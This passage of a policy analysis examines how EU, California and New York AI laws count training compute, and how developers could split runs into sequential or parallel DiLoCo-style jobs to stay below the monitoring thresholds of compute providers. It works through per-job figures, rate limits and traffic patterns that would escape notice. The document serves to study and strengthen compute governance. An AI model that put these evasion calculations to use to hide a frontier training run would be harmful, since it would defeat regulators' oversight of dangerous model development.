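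Splitting a run would have widened the gap, because a cluster met the test only if it was in a single data centre and had links faster than 100 gigabits per second. Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an analysis for the law firm Fenwick, points out that training across several sites might avoid the test. He notes that SB 1047, an earlier California bill, used the same figures for networking and speed but dropped the single data centre requirement. Harned extends the point to the 10²⁶ limit for models, but the cluster condition appears only in the part on foreign customers. A developer's own duty to report depended only on the total amount of computing, wherever it took place.

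#### The EU

The AI Act presumes systemic risk when a model's "cumulative" training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets "cumulative", although only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. The Commission considers the large pre-training run the start of a model's lifecycle. It treats anything the same company later does to the model, or has others do on its behalf, as part of the same model's development, whether before or after release. Other considerations apply when an unrelated company modifies the model.

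As a general rule, developers should count all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities, including some that does not change the model's parameters. A developer that trains on synthetic data (examples generated by a model) and keeps the data private must count the computing used to generate it, including for examples it discards. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps ten must count the computing for all 100. Under this rule, Meta would count the computing used to generate the candidate fine-tuning answers that it rejected. A developer that merges existing models, or starts from the weights of one, also counts the computing used to produce those weights.

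Developers may leave out evaluations, safety tests and experiments run only to inform the staff. They may also leave out the training of a reward model, a separate model that scores answers during reinforcement learning. The most consequential exclusion concerns distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". The computing used to train the teacher does not count towards the student's total. Harned describes a possible gap in which a company trains a teacher with more than 10²⁵ operations, never offers it in the EU, and sells only a student that is almost as capable. The Commission could still designate the student as a systemic-risk model based on its capabilities, even if the student's own compute count is below 10²⁵.

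JD Supra reports that New York's RAISE Act, as originally signed, also covered models distilled from frontier models if the computing cost more than $5 million. A frontier model had to have used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. The amended Act drops the cost tests and the provision on distillation.

EU developers can estimate the total with either the hardware formula or the one based on parameters and training tokens. Developers count every operation equally, whatever the number format, so training in 8-bit arithmetic does not lower the total. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the hardware formula to each period and adds the results. Restarts therefore don't affect the total, and Meta's run comes to the same figure whether it is treated as one job or as 600.

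The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, provided they reflect the developer's best judgement. A developer could therefore report 8 × 10²⁴ operations in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10²⁵. A total that turns out to be slightly above the threshold is weak evidence that the developer tried to evade the rule.

Developers must estimate a model's training compute before the large pre-training run begins. If they expect to cross 10²⁵ operations, they must notify the Commission within two weeks and explain how they calculated the figure. If they expect to stay below that threshold, they must still track the total throughout the model's life, in case later training takes it over. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026.

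#### California and New York

California's governor approved SB 53 on 29 September 2025. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), its limit of 10²⁶ operations covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has substantially the same definition. Neither definition mentions synthetic data. A lawyer could argue that generating private training data is part of "training" a model, but the wording doesn't settle the question, unlike that of the EU guidelines.

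Both laws cover a developer once it has started to train a frontier model. New York also requires that the developer itself has used, or intends to use, more than the threshold amount of computing, so a company that uses only a little to adapt someone else's frontier model isn't covered there. In both states, the heaviest duties fall on developers whose annual revenues, including those of their affiliates, exceed $500 million. The scope of California's law may also change, because the state's technology department must review the definitions every year, according to National Law Review.

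Neither state requires a developer to report a training run simply because it crosses the threshold. Mayer Brown (2025) lists four duties under SB 53: to publish a framework for managing risks, to post a report before releasing a new frontier model, to send the state assessments of catastrophic risk, and to report serious safety incidents. New York's duties are similar, with penalties of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation. The Act lists what a developer's report on a new model must contain, including the languages the model supports, but the list doesn't include the amount of training compute. The developer need never give the regulator that figure, even though it determines whether the law applies.

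### Why splitting does not remove the duty

Under a rule that counts operations per model, splitting the work into smaller jobs does not change the developer's obligations. In the invented example, the developer has to add 6.2 × 10²⁵ and 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and the total is above 10²⁶ however many jobs the work took, even if the stages ran at different providers or months apart.

The duty can also begin before the total reaches the threshold. If the New York developer planned both stages from the start, it already intended to use more than 10²⁶ operations when it launched the first job. An EU developer with the same plan would have to notify the Commission that it expected to cross 10²⁵, even if it meant to stop and resume training every day.

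Two companies might try to divide the model's training between them, so that each used only half the computing. New York's Act requires that a person has used the threshold amount, or intends to, and it defines a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert". On a plain reading, that would cover two companies carrying out a joint plan. If one company published a model and the other later decided independently to train it further, the Act might cover neither. In the EU, the second company would have to check the rules for those who modify other companies' models.

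An owner can legally avoid a reporting threshold for clusters by splitting the hardware. If the law applies only to installations above 10²⁰ operations per second, an owner who builds two smaller ones in different cities does not have to report either. If the law instead counts the computation used for each model, splitting a run does not remove the developer's duty to report and can only hide a failure to do so.

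Concealment may still work, because outsiders don't see the units that the law uses. In the example, the first provider has records of a customer using 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly half of them to serve an older model. The second provider has records of 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Each can apply the hardware formula to its own part, but only the developer knows that the two parts belong together, so neither provider can calculate the model's total if the developer stays silent. A monitor that sees only single jobs has even less information, since the largest job performs less than 1% of the threshold number of operations.

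The laws now in place do little to bring these records together. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only host other developers' models are not frontier developers under the RAISE Act, so a compute provider does not fall under the law just by renting out chips. The EU's duty to notify likewise falls on whoever places the model on the market. Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that developers' own reports may be unreliable because the incentives to obscure results are growing. They criticised both the executive order and the AI Act, then still a proposal, for lacking practical ways, such as random inspections, to catch false reports.

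The Commission can also find unreported models by their capabilities. It can classify a model on that basis and fine a developer that failed to give the required notice. If a small company releases a model that matches the best available, the Commission has reason to ask how much computing went into it, whatever the job records look like. But this happens too late to assess the model before its release, and it helps very little with a model that the developer never offers to anyone else.

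### When splitting is compute structuring

Seferis and Fist define compute structuring by its purpose, which is to avoid regulation. It includes splitting a run into smaller jobs and disguising it, for example by adding fake internet traffic so that training looks like inference. A definition based only on form would be far too broad, though simpler to apply. If structuring meant any division of a large run into jobs below a threshold, Meta would have done it hundreds of times in 54 days because of hardware failures.

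Restarting after a failure is therefore not structuring, because the developer would have preferred the job to continue and loses time with each break. The records are also consistent with an accident, since the jobs end at irregular intervals and the same customer resumes on mostly the same machines.

Renting from two providers is harder to judge. Suppose the developer in the example moved its model because the first provider had no more chips to rent. This isn't structuring either, but both providers' job records, however detailed, would be the same if the developer had moved to keep the total at each one below 10²⁶. Other evidence might distinguish the two cases. A refused request for more chips would support the innocent explanation, while internal messages about the threshold or a false description of the work to either provider would count against it.

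Splitting a run to stay under a limit is structuring, even if the attempt fails in law because the EU's count would still include the total. Training a smaller model for the same reason is different because there is no larger run to find. A developer that plans for 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, reads the AI Act and decides to stop at 9 × 10²⁴ has complied with the rule, provided it also counts the operations used for later training and for generating private synthetic data. Regulators may still be unhappy to see models cluster just below the limit.

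Mixed motives are probably more common than any of these clear-cut cases. A developer may choose a second provider because it is cheaper and also like that neither provider sees everything. Seferis and Fist don't specify in their definition how much of the motive has to concern regulation. Their proposed method flags a customer for inspection, and people then have to work out the explanation.

Under a count per model, an inspector can first check whether the developer has met the duties that the total triggers, which is simpler than establishing why it split the work. A developer that rents from two providers and notifies the Commission of the full amount has hidden nothing from it, whatever its reasons for the split. If the total is clearly over the threshold and the developer has not given notice, it has broken the rule, even if it split the work only because of a chip shortage. Motive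 would still matter for the size of the penalty and for whether the inspector should look for more pieces.

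## Splitting a run into jobs that follow one another

Sequential splitting divides a training run into consecutive jobs, each resuming from the last checkpoint. Seferis and Fist call it the most straightforward and economical kind of compute structuring, because the training stays almost the same and only the logistics change. The chips process the same text and produce practically the same model whether the run takes one job or forty. The only added costs are for storing the checkpoint, sometimes moving it, and restarting.

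### What a planned stop costs

Some developers already train this way for reasons other than avoiding detection. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) describes how Swiss institutions trained Apertus, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, on a public supercomputer whose scheduler ends each job at a time limit. Shortly before the limit, the scheduler sends the job a warning, the training software saves a final checkpoint, and the next job resumes from it without losing progress. The run took about three months and more than six million GPU-hours. A developer could use the same arrangement to keep every job below a threshold.

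*From Detection to Recovery* reports measured times for saving and restarting the training of a 102-billion-parameter model on 480 B200s. A checkpoint took up about 1.3 terabytes, and the cluster wrote it in 18 to 32 seconds. Reloading everything at the start of a session took 33 minutes on average. Operators who stopped a session just after a checkpoint lost three to six minutes of training, compared with an average of about an hour when a session ended abnormally. A planned stop therefore delays training by around 40 minutes, and three of them would lengthen an 88-day run by about 0.1%. Even if each restart took eight hours, as one did on this cluster because of a data-loading fault, the three would add about 1%.

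Saving a checkpoint to outside storage need not slow training much either. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes training a 120-billion-parameter model on a single node that the provider could reclaim at any time. In the first version of the software, uploads cut the speed from nearly 60,000 tokens per second to about 4,000. After the engineers separated the upload from the training process, the speed stayed at 56,000 to 57,000.

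Moving a run to another cluster takes longer than continuing on the same one. A 1.3-terabyte checkpoint takes only about 17 minutes to copy over a link of 10 gigabits per second, but the 63 terabytes of prepared text for Apertus would take 14 hours, unless the developer copied them in advance. The new cluster may also need weeks of adjustment. Coles and colleagues report that their early runs restarted often and varied widely in speed until engineers fixed problems with storage, drivers and the network.

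The next job can use a different number of chips. *ByteCheckpoint* (2024) reports 1,870 cases in six months, on one AI platform, in which engineers divided a checkpoint differently to fit a new arrangement of chips and then resumed pre-training. A monitor therefore can't assume that two jobs belong to different runs just because one used 8,000 chips and the other 6,000.

### Four jobs below the threshold

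Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s, at 40% of their 16-bit peak:

100,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 ≈ 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

At this rate the run takes about 88 days. If the developer stops every 22 days and starts a new job from the checkpoint, the provider's records change as follows.

| | One job | Four jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in use | 100,000 | 100,000 |
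| Throughput (FLOP per second) | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| Longest job | 88 days | 22 days |
| Largest job (FLOP) | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 7.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Whole run (FLOP) | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 3.0 × 10²⁶ |

A monitor that compares each job with a threshold of 10²⁶ would flag a run at three times the threshold in the first case and flag nothing in the second. On this cluster, any job shorter than 29 days stays below the threshold. The four jobs wouldn't look unusually short, either. *From Detection to Recovery* counts 224 multi-node sessions in 73 days, the longest of which lasted 9.3 days, so 22-day jobs would look less fragmented than that run, which wasn't split to avoid detection.

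Splitting a run into sequential jobs removes job duration as a sign of large-scale training. It doesn't change the chip count, because pausing a run doesn't reduce the operations per second it needs while running.

### Measuring the rate as well as the total

Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to estimate both the total number of operations and the throughput. Their reason is that a customer who trains a model in stages, under several accounts or at several providers, may never reach the reportable total at any one of them, but still computes at a rate that corresponds to it. Seferis and Fist go further, claiming that splitting the run makes no difference once a provider monitors throughput.

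A regulator can derive a rate limit by dividing the threshold by the length of the slowest run it wants to catch. For 10²⁶ FLOP and three years (about 9.5 × 10⁷ seconds), this gives:

10²⁶ ÷ (9.5 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

Each of the four jobs runs at about 37 times this rate, and the provider can see that from the chip count on the day the job starts. Long pauses between the jobs wouldn't help the developer, as long as the monitor measures the rate while a job is running instead of averaging it over a period that includes the pauses.

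The limit has to be far lower than the former US executive order's limit for clusters, because even the 100,000 chips in the example have a combined 16-bit peak just below the order's limit. The three-year limit corresponds to a peak of about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, which is 38 times lower than the order's.

However, a provider can't use the rate in place of the total, because someone who tests 100,000 chips for ten minutes also exceeds the limit without training anything. The claim that splitting makes no difference is right about visibility, since every large piece stands out, but a provider still has to add up the pieces to know whether they amount to 10²⁶ FLOP. Seferis and Fist's full procedure checks the rate and also adds up the pieces.

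### How many chips a slow run needs

The developer can get below a rate limit by using fewer chips for longer. The table shows what 10²⁶ FLOP requires, first with 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation and then with FP8 at the 44% utilisation NVIDIA measured on a small cluster.

| Length of run | Rate needed (FLOP per second) | H100s, 16-bit | H100s, FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 32,500 | 14,800 |
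| 18 months | 2.1 × 10¹⁸ | 5,300 | 2,400 |
| 3 years | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 2,700 | 1,200 |

Seferis and Fist assume that developers would be willing to spend at most 18 months training a frontier model. They regard a method as "effectively safe" if it forces an evader to take three years or more, because by then the state of the art will have advanced and governments will have had time to react. They would set the rate limit low enough that a frontier run that stays under it takes three to four years.

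If a provider assumes 16-bit arithmetic and sets its limit at 2,700 H100s, a customer who trains in FP8 on 2,000 chips stays below the limit and finishes in less than two years. To ensure that such a customer needs at least three years, the provider would have to set the limit at about 1,200 H100s.

The delay grows in proportion to the number of operations a model needs. The developer in the four-job example needs three times as many and would take nine years to finish on 2,700 chips with 16-bit arithmetic. A limit derived from the legal threshold therefore delays the models furthest above that threshold the most.

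### Why commercial runs rarely last years

A run that takes several years starts on hardware and with methods that are out of date by the time it ends. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this into a simple model. A developer with a fixed budget wants as much computing as possible by a deadline and has to choose when to buy its chips. If the computing power that a dollar buys grows at a rate g per year, a developer that starts L years before the deadline gets an amount proportional to:

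L × e^(−gL)

The first factor rises when the developer starts earlier, and the second falls because the chips it buys are older. The product is largest when L = 1/g. With hardware progress alone, Sevilla and colleagues put g at 0.28, so the best length is 3.6 years. Better algorithms make each operation more effective, which adds 0.54 to g and cuts the best length to 1.2 years. In May 2026 they added a case in which the developer keeps buying new chips during the run as its budget grows, but keeps its original algorithms. The best length is then 10.2 months.

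Epoch AI, the source of the model, has since updated the inputs. It now estimates that each year algorithms improve threefold and hardware gives 1.35 times as much computing per dollar. As continuous rates these are 1.10 and 0.30, which add up to 1.40, so the best length for a run is 1 ÷ 1.40 years, or 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Training times for frontier language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and would reach this length around May 2027 if that growth continued.

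If only hardware improved, a three-year run would be close to ideal. The case against it depends on algorithmic progress, which is harder to measure than hardware progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates, from just under threefold to fourfold a year, while Epoch AI's own interval is twofold to sixfold.

The formula can also be used to calculate how much a developer loses by choosing another length. With Epoch AI's updated rates, a 90-day run gives 66% as much computing, adjusted for better algorithms, as a run of the best length with the same budget and deadline. An 18-month run gives 70%, and a three-year run gives 17%. In this model, a developer that buys its chips loses nothing by training for 18 months instead of the usual three months, but loses most of the computing it could have had if it trains for three years. Seferis and Fist put their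 cutoff in roughly the same range.

Developers don't seem to plan their runs like this. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared the model with 95 past runs. The longest had lasted six months, which fits all but the tightest of the limits the post tested. But the average run used a type of GPU that had been on the market for two and a half years and cost about twice as much per operation as the best available hardware. Few developers can therefore have timed their runs to get the newest chips. Commenting later on the post, a member of Epoch AI agreed that developers mostly weigh the gains from further training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. He still expected about a year to be the practical maximum while progress continues at its recent pace.

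Sevilla and colleagues point out that their model doesn't fit customers who rent a small part of a provider's capacity. A renter can use many chips briefly and then return them, so it benefits from waiting for better hardware and then training quickly. This helps the monitor, because the cheapest plan for a renter is also the easiest to notice.

### An actor content to lag

Sevilla and colleagues defend their use of a deadline by saying that other developers will outclass a laboratory that trains for too long. That limits the length of runs that produce leading models, but it does not rule out slower runs by, for example, a patient state programme with no market share to lose.

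Such an actor would still have little reason to train for three years. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, three years of progress reduce the compute needed for the same capability by a factor of 27. Instead of starting a 10²⁶ FLOP run now, the actor could wait two years and nine months, train with about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and have an equally capable model at about the same time. At 40% utilisation, this would take 1,200 H100s for 90 days. The number of chips ranges from 150 to 4,000 across Epoch AI's interval for algorithmic progress, and progress may well be slower for smaller models.

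That makes monitoring harder, because on the central estimate the late, short run stays below both the three-year rate limit and the legal threshold without any splitting. Algorithmic progress makes the slow hidden run unattractive mainly because a patient actor can reach the same capability more easily by waiting and doing the short run.

The slow run makes more sense for an actor that can't count on future progress, for instance because the leading companies keep their methods secret. It also makes more sense if the actor can improve the run along the way. When *The longest training run* appeared on LessWrong, a reader objected that developers can resume from a checkpoint even after improving the learning method, so a long run need not keep the methods it began with. The actor can change the training data, the software or the chips at each break in a split run. A new model design is harder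 to adopt, because the saved parameters were trained for the old one. If the actor could adopt every improvement midway, only hardware progress would count against a long run, and three years would be a sensible length again.

### Who else falls under a low limit

A provider applying a three-year rate limit would have flagged Apertus, a publicly funded project that published its data pipeline and training code. At the run's full scale of 4,096 GPUs, each GPU processed about 723 tokens per second. By the rule of six, that is 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second in total, slightly above the limit of 1.1 × 10¹⁸. But the whole run took only about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, one fifteenth of 10²⁶.

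Many other users have as much computing power or more. An A100 has about a third of an H100's peak 16-bit performance, so Meta's research cluster RSC-1, with 16,000 A100s, is equivalent to roughly 5,000 H100s. Inference services would also reach the limit. If 16,384 H100s can serve 50 million people, as in the earlier example, 2,700 can serve about eight million, a fairly modest number for an AI service today.

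The number of clusters with more than 2,700 or 5,300 H100s is uncertain. Epoch AI's database of GPU clusters could give a partial answer, because it lists a size in "H100 equivalents" for 460 of its 482 records, but its documentation doesn't include a count by size. The documentation's example entry is Frontier, a US Department of Energy supercomputer, with 7,283 H100 equivalents. This unit is based on the H100's peak 8-bit performance, so Frontier would count as about twice as many H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. Even a complete count of clusters wouldn't give the number of customers, because several customers may share a large cluster and one customer may rent parts of several clusters.

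A fixed limit will cover more customers each year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. A customer whose use grew at that rate would go from 1,050 H100s to more than 2,700 in the same time.

Regulators could raise the limit as ordinary use grows, but algorithmic progress is a reason to lower it. Seferis and Fist recommend revisiting thresholds regularly because the same capability takes less computing each year. If a regulator divided the 10²⁶ threshold by three every year to keep up, the three-year limit would fall from 2,700 H100s to 900 after one year and 300 after two. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ already implies a limit of about 270 H100s, or 34 eight-chip servers.

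Seferis and Fist accept false alarms partly because so few companies can afford to train a frontier model. There may be few customers with tens of thousands of chips, but a limit of 2,700 also covers universities, public laboratories and medium-sized AI services. The burden on them depends on what happens after they are flagged. Inspecting all of them would be expensive and intrusive. Requiring the provider to keep their usage records for three years, so that it could add up successive jobs later, would cost much less.

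## Splitting a run into jobs that run at the same time

Parallel splitting divides a training run into jobs that run at the same time and combine their results. Each job processes a share of the text on a share of the chips, so it performs fewer operations per second than the whole run. A limit on operations per second can therefore miss every job, even if it would catch every job in a run split sequentially.

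Here is the earlier run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s, divided in three ways and ignoring any loss of efficiency:

| | Four jobs in a row | Four jobs at once | Forty jobs at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips per job | 100,000 | 25,000 | 2,500 |
| Throughput per job (FLOP per second) | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 9.9 × 10¹⁸ | 9.9 × 10¹⁷ |
| Length of each job | 22 days | 88 days | 88 days |
| FLOP per job | 7.5 × 10²⁵ | 7.5 × 10²⁵ | 7.5 × 10²⁴ |

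Each of the forty jobs is just below the three-year rate limit of 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Each job still lasts 88 days, but a customer who holds 2,500 chips for three months could be a university or a medium-sized AI service. A provider would have to add up the forty jobs to recognize a frontier run.

### Why the chips had to be close together

In parallel splitting, each job trains its own copy of the model by data parallelism, which ordinarily requires the copies to pool their gradients after every step. A gradient contains one number for each parameter, so for Llama 3.1 405B it takes up as much space as the model, 810 gigabytes in 16-bit form. At about six seconds a step, each copy would have to send:

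810 gigabytes × 8 bits ÷ 6 seconds ≈ 1,080 gigabits per second

It would have to receive about as much. Links inside a data centre can carry this much traffic because many chips share the load, but ordinary connections between sites are far slower. In an extreme example from Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the exchanges alone would take about 5,000 years for a model with 671 billion parameters over typical home connections, which upload about 60 megabits per second.

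Developers with enough money can lay faster links. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* reports that Google trained its first Gemini model across several data centres. It also quotes an industry analyst who says that Microsoft has signed contracts worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its sites. Developers may spread a run across sites simply to get enough electricity, since it is easier to find one gigawatt in each of ten places than ten gigawatts in one. Epoch AI considers training of this kind easy to track, because it still takes large data centres and a dedicated fibre network. Monitoring becomes harder if the jobs need only ordinary connections.

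### Training separately and exchanging rarely

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, made the copies communicate much less often. The name stands for "distributed low-communication" training. Every site starts with the same parameters and trains its own copy for a number of steps, H, without contacting the others. It then works out how far its parameters have moved. The sites average these movements:

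average movement = (1/M) × sum over the M copies of (starting parameters − parameters after H steps)

The average serves as one large correction to the shared model. All sites then repeat the process from the corrected parameters. Each exchange is still about as large as the model, but if H is 500, the sites need only one exchange where ordinary training needs 500.

The copies drift apart between exchanges, so the result differs mathematically from that of ordinary training. To see how much quality the method loses, Douillard and colleagues trained models of 60 to 400 million parameters on eight "workers", or groups of chips. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With 150 million parameters, the method reached 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training that used the same amount of computation and exchanged gradients at every step. Training with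 eight times as many updates, one after another, reached 14.72 but took eight times as long.

Perplexity was only 2.9% higher when the workers synchronized every 1,000 steps instead of every 50. These models were about a thousandth the size of Llama 3.1 405B, though, so the experiment showed that the method could work but not whether it would work at a useful scale.

### Results up to 2026

DiLoCo reduced the total traffic but not its peak, because all the parameters still had to move at once while the chips waited. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, exchanged one part of the model at a time, continued training during the exchange and shortened each transmitted number to four bits. In their simulation of a 100-billion-parameter model, chips could spend 95% of their time computing with links of 1 to 5 gigabits per second, whereas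 ordinary data parallelism needed 300 gigabits per second. They also trained real models with up to 4 billion parameters, which performed about as well as ordinarily trained ones, but they used only two copies of the model.

Prime Intellect, a company that develops decentralised training, had already applied the basic method over the internet. Its INTELLECT-1 model has 10 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens, using up to 14 sites and 112 H100s. The sites trained for 100 steps at a time, which took about 38 minutes, and then spent 8.3 minutes exchanging updates in 8-bit form. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% in a later comparison on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Meta's older and smaller Llama 2 7B scored 41.7%, although it had trained on twice as much text.

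That comparison comes from *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a much larger run. The model has 72 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with suitable hardware could take part, and up to 20 participants contributed to each round. Each participant needed at least eight B200 chips, eight of which fit in one server. Participants trained for 30 steps between exchanges. They sent only the most important changes, which made each update over 146 times smaller than a full 32-bit update. Together, the two measures cut traffic by a factor of about 4,400.

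Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above two centrally trained models of similar size, K2 (65.5%) and Llama 2 70B (65.6%). On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scored 80.6%, below K2 (82.9%) and Llama 2 70B (84.3%). The three models learned from different data, and the other two trained on more tokens, so these scores can't isolate how much the decentralised method reduced performance. But a badly trained model would not have come so close, so the scores do rule out a large failure of the method at this size.

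Google DeepMind's controlled tests are more informative about quality, but they involve smaller models. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) let groups of chips continue at their own pace while a central program merges updates from whichever groups are ready. With eight groups, models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters matched ordinary training. An accompanying post, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), reports average benchmark accuracy of 64.1%, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training. It also describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which data centres can often get from existing connections.

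| Work | Largest model trained | Copies or sites | Reduction in communication | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo, 2023 | 0.4 billion | 8 copies | 500 times less in total | Slightly better than ordinary training with the same compute |
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | Up to 14 sites | About 400 times less in total | No controlled comparison |
| Streaming DiLoCo, 2025 | 4 billion | 2 copies | About 100 times less bandwidth | Similar to ordinary training |
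| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | Up to 20 participants | About 4,400 times less in total | Mixed results against centrally trained models |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2026 | 12 billion | 4 regions (8 groups in the quality tests) | 0.84 instead of 198 gigabits per second in simulation | Equal or nearly equal up to 9 billion |

The reductions are not all measured the same way. The totals for INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B are relative to exchanging a full 32-bit update at every step, while the figures for the Streaming and Decoupled versions are about the speed of the links.

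When Seferis and Fist wrote, the only tests they knew of used models of about 100 million to 1 billion parameters and four servers of eight H100s each. They said nobody knew whether the approach would work for frontier models. That is still true, but the largest published model is now about 70 times the size of the largest they considered.

The newer experiments also show that parallel jobs in the same run don't have to use the same type of chip, start on the same day or last equally long. A monitor can therefore rely less on these similarities to recognise jobs that belong together. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained one model on two generations of Google's chips, which ran at different speeds. In another test, they started with four groups and added up to twelve more whenever spare chips were available. At least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B, with no more than 20 in any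 round.

Developers may want to divide runs this way for reliability, even if no law gives them a reason to. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated failures on 1.2 million chips, assuming that each chip failed about once a year. Ordinary training did useful work 58% of the time, even when it could continue without the failed chips. With eight separate groups, the share rose to 88%. If very large runs become common, a provider may see many that are split into loosely connected jobs for this reason.

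### What it costs to use many copies

Quality tends to fall as the number of copies grows. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that the updates from different copies are almost at right angles, so they partly cancel out when averaged. If M updates each have length R, their average is only about R/√M long. With 16 copies, the shared model would move about a quarter as far as any one copy did. A different method of averaging recovered much of the lost quality, but the 2-billion-parameter model was still slightly worse with 16 copies than with two, four or eight.

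Epoch AI uses the results in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), a study of how DiLoCo performs at different sizes, to estimate how much extra compute a split run needs. Going from one copy to eight reduces quality about as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 copies would need six times as much compute as a single cluster to reach the same quality. By the same rule, the run in the first table would need about 1.3 times as much compute with four jobs and twice as much with forty.

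These figures are rough, and they probably overstate the penalty for a large model trained on a lot of text. In Douillard, Rush and colleagues' tests on a 2-billion-parameter model, training with eight copies did slightly worse than ordinary training after 26 billion tokens (54.4% against 55.1% on text benchmarks) but slightly better after 1.3 trillion (64.9% against 64.5%). But their paper also cites a 2025 study by Acker and colleagues, whose version of DiLoCo did worse than ordinary training and did not catch up during fine-tuning.

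The extra operations don't help a developer stay below a legal threshold, because laws that count operations per model include them. If forty jobs needed twice the compute, the example run would reach 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 3 × 10²⁶.

### How far the largest run is from the frontier

Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP by the rule of six, one eightieth of the compute for Llama 3.1 405B and one twentieth of the EU's threshold. Its participants together performed about 8 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so even a single customer running the whole project on one cluster would have stayed far below the three-year rate limit. The run is evidence that splitting works technically, but the model stayed below the legal thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP.

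In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs, which link chips over the internet, had used 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousand times less than the largest models of the time. The compute used in decentralised runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will, mainly because volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips. It considers bandwidth a smaller obstacle and thinks that training at frontier scale over the internet is probably feasible.

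Such a network could cross a legal threshold even without reaching the frontier. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, performed 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak to simulate proteins. Epoch AI calculates that a training network with that throughput could complete about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, which is twice the EU's threshold.

A chip shortage would not stop a developer that already had the money for 100,000 H100s and wanted to spread them over several providers. Epoch AI expects frontier companies to avoid training over the internet because they can afford more efficient data centres. This is a good reason to think few will choose it for commercial purposes, but it hardly applies to a developer or a state willing to pay extra for secrecy. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) found in a simulation that clusters below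 proposed registration limits could together pass legal thresholds, at a growing loss of efficiency.

### Would a provider notice the traffic?

Parallel jobs have to communicate, so a provider may be able to recognise them by their traffic, depending on how much data they send and what the provider compares that amount with.

Suppose a developer splits the training of Llama 3.1 405B into eight jobs of 2,048 chips. Each job trains its own copy of the model at six seconds a step, and the copies exchange 16-bit updates every 500 steps, or every 50 minutes. On average, each copy sends:

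810 gigabytes × 8 bits ÷ 3,000 seconds ≈ 2.2 gigabits per second

Each copy sends about 23 terabytes a day and receives about the same amount. With 4-bit numbers, as in Streaming DiLoCo, each copy would send about 0.5 gigabits per second.

*Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, calls DiLoCo's exchanges "bandwidth-heavy". Exchanges heavy enough to delay training may still look ordinary to a cloud provider. 2.2 gigabits per second is enough for only about 430 people watching online video at 5 megabits per second each.

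Ordinary AI training can produce nearly as much traffic as the parallel job. The 102-billion-parameter model in *From Detection to Recovery* had checkpoints of about 1.3 terabytes. At the same ratio, a 405-billion-parameter model's checkpoint would be about 5.2 terabytes. A developer that copied one to outside storage every six hours would send an average of 1.9 gigabits per second. This backup traffic would be mostly outbound, whereas the parallel job would receive about as much data as it sent.

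The traffic is more noticeable when compared with that of a text-based inference service. In the earlier example, 16,384 H100s processed about 4 million tokens per second, so 2,048 would process about 500,000. At roughly four bytes per token, the text takes only 16 megabits per second, less than a hundredth of what the parallel job sends. Services that handle images or video would need much more bandwidth, and the provider may not know which kind a customer runs.

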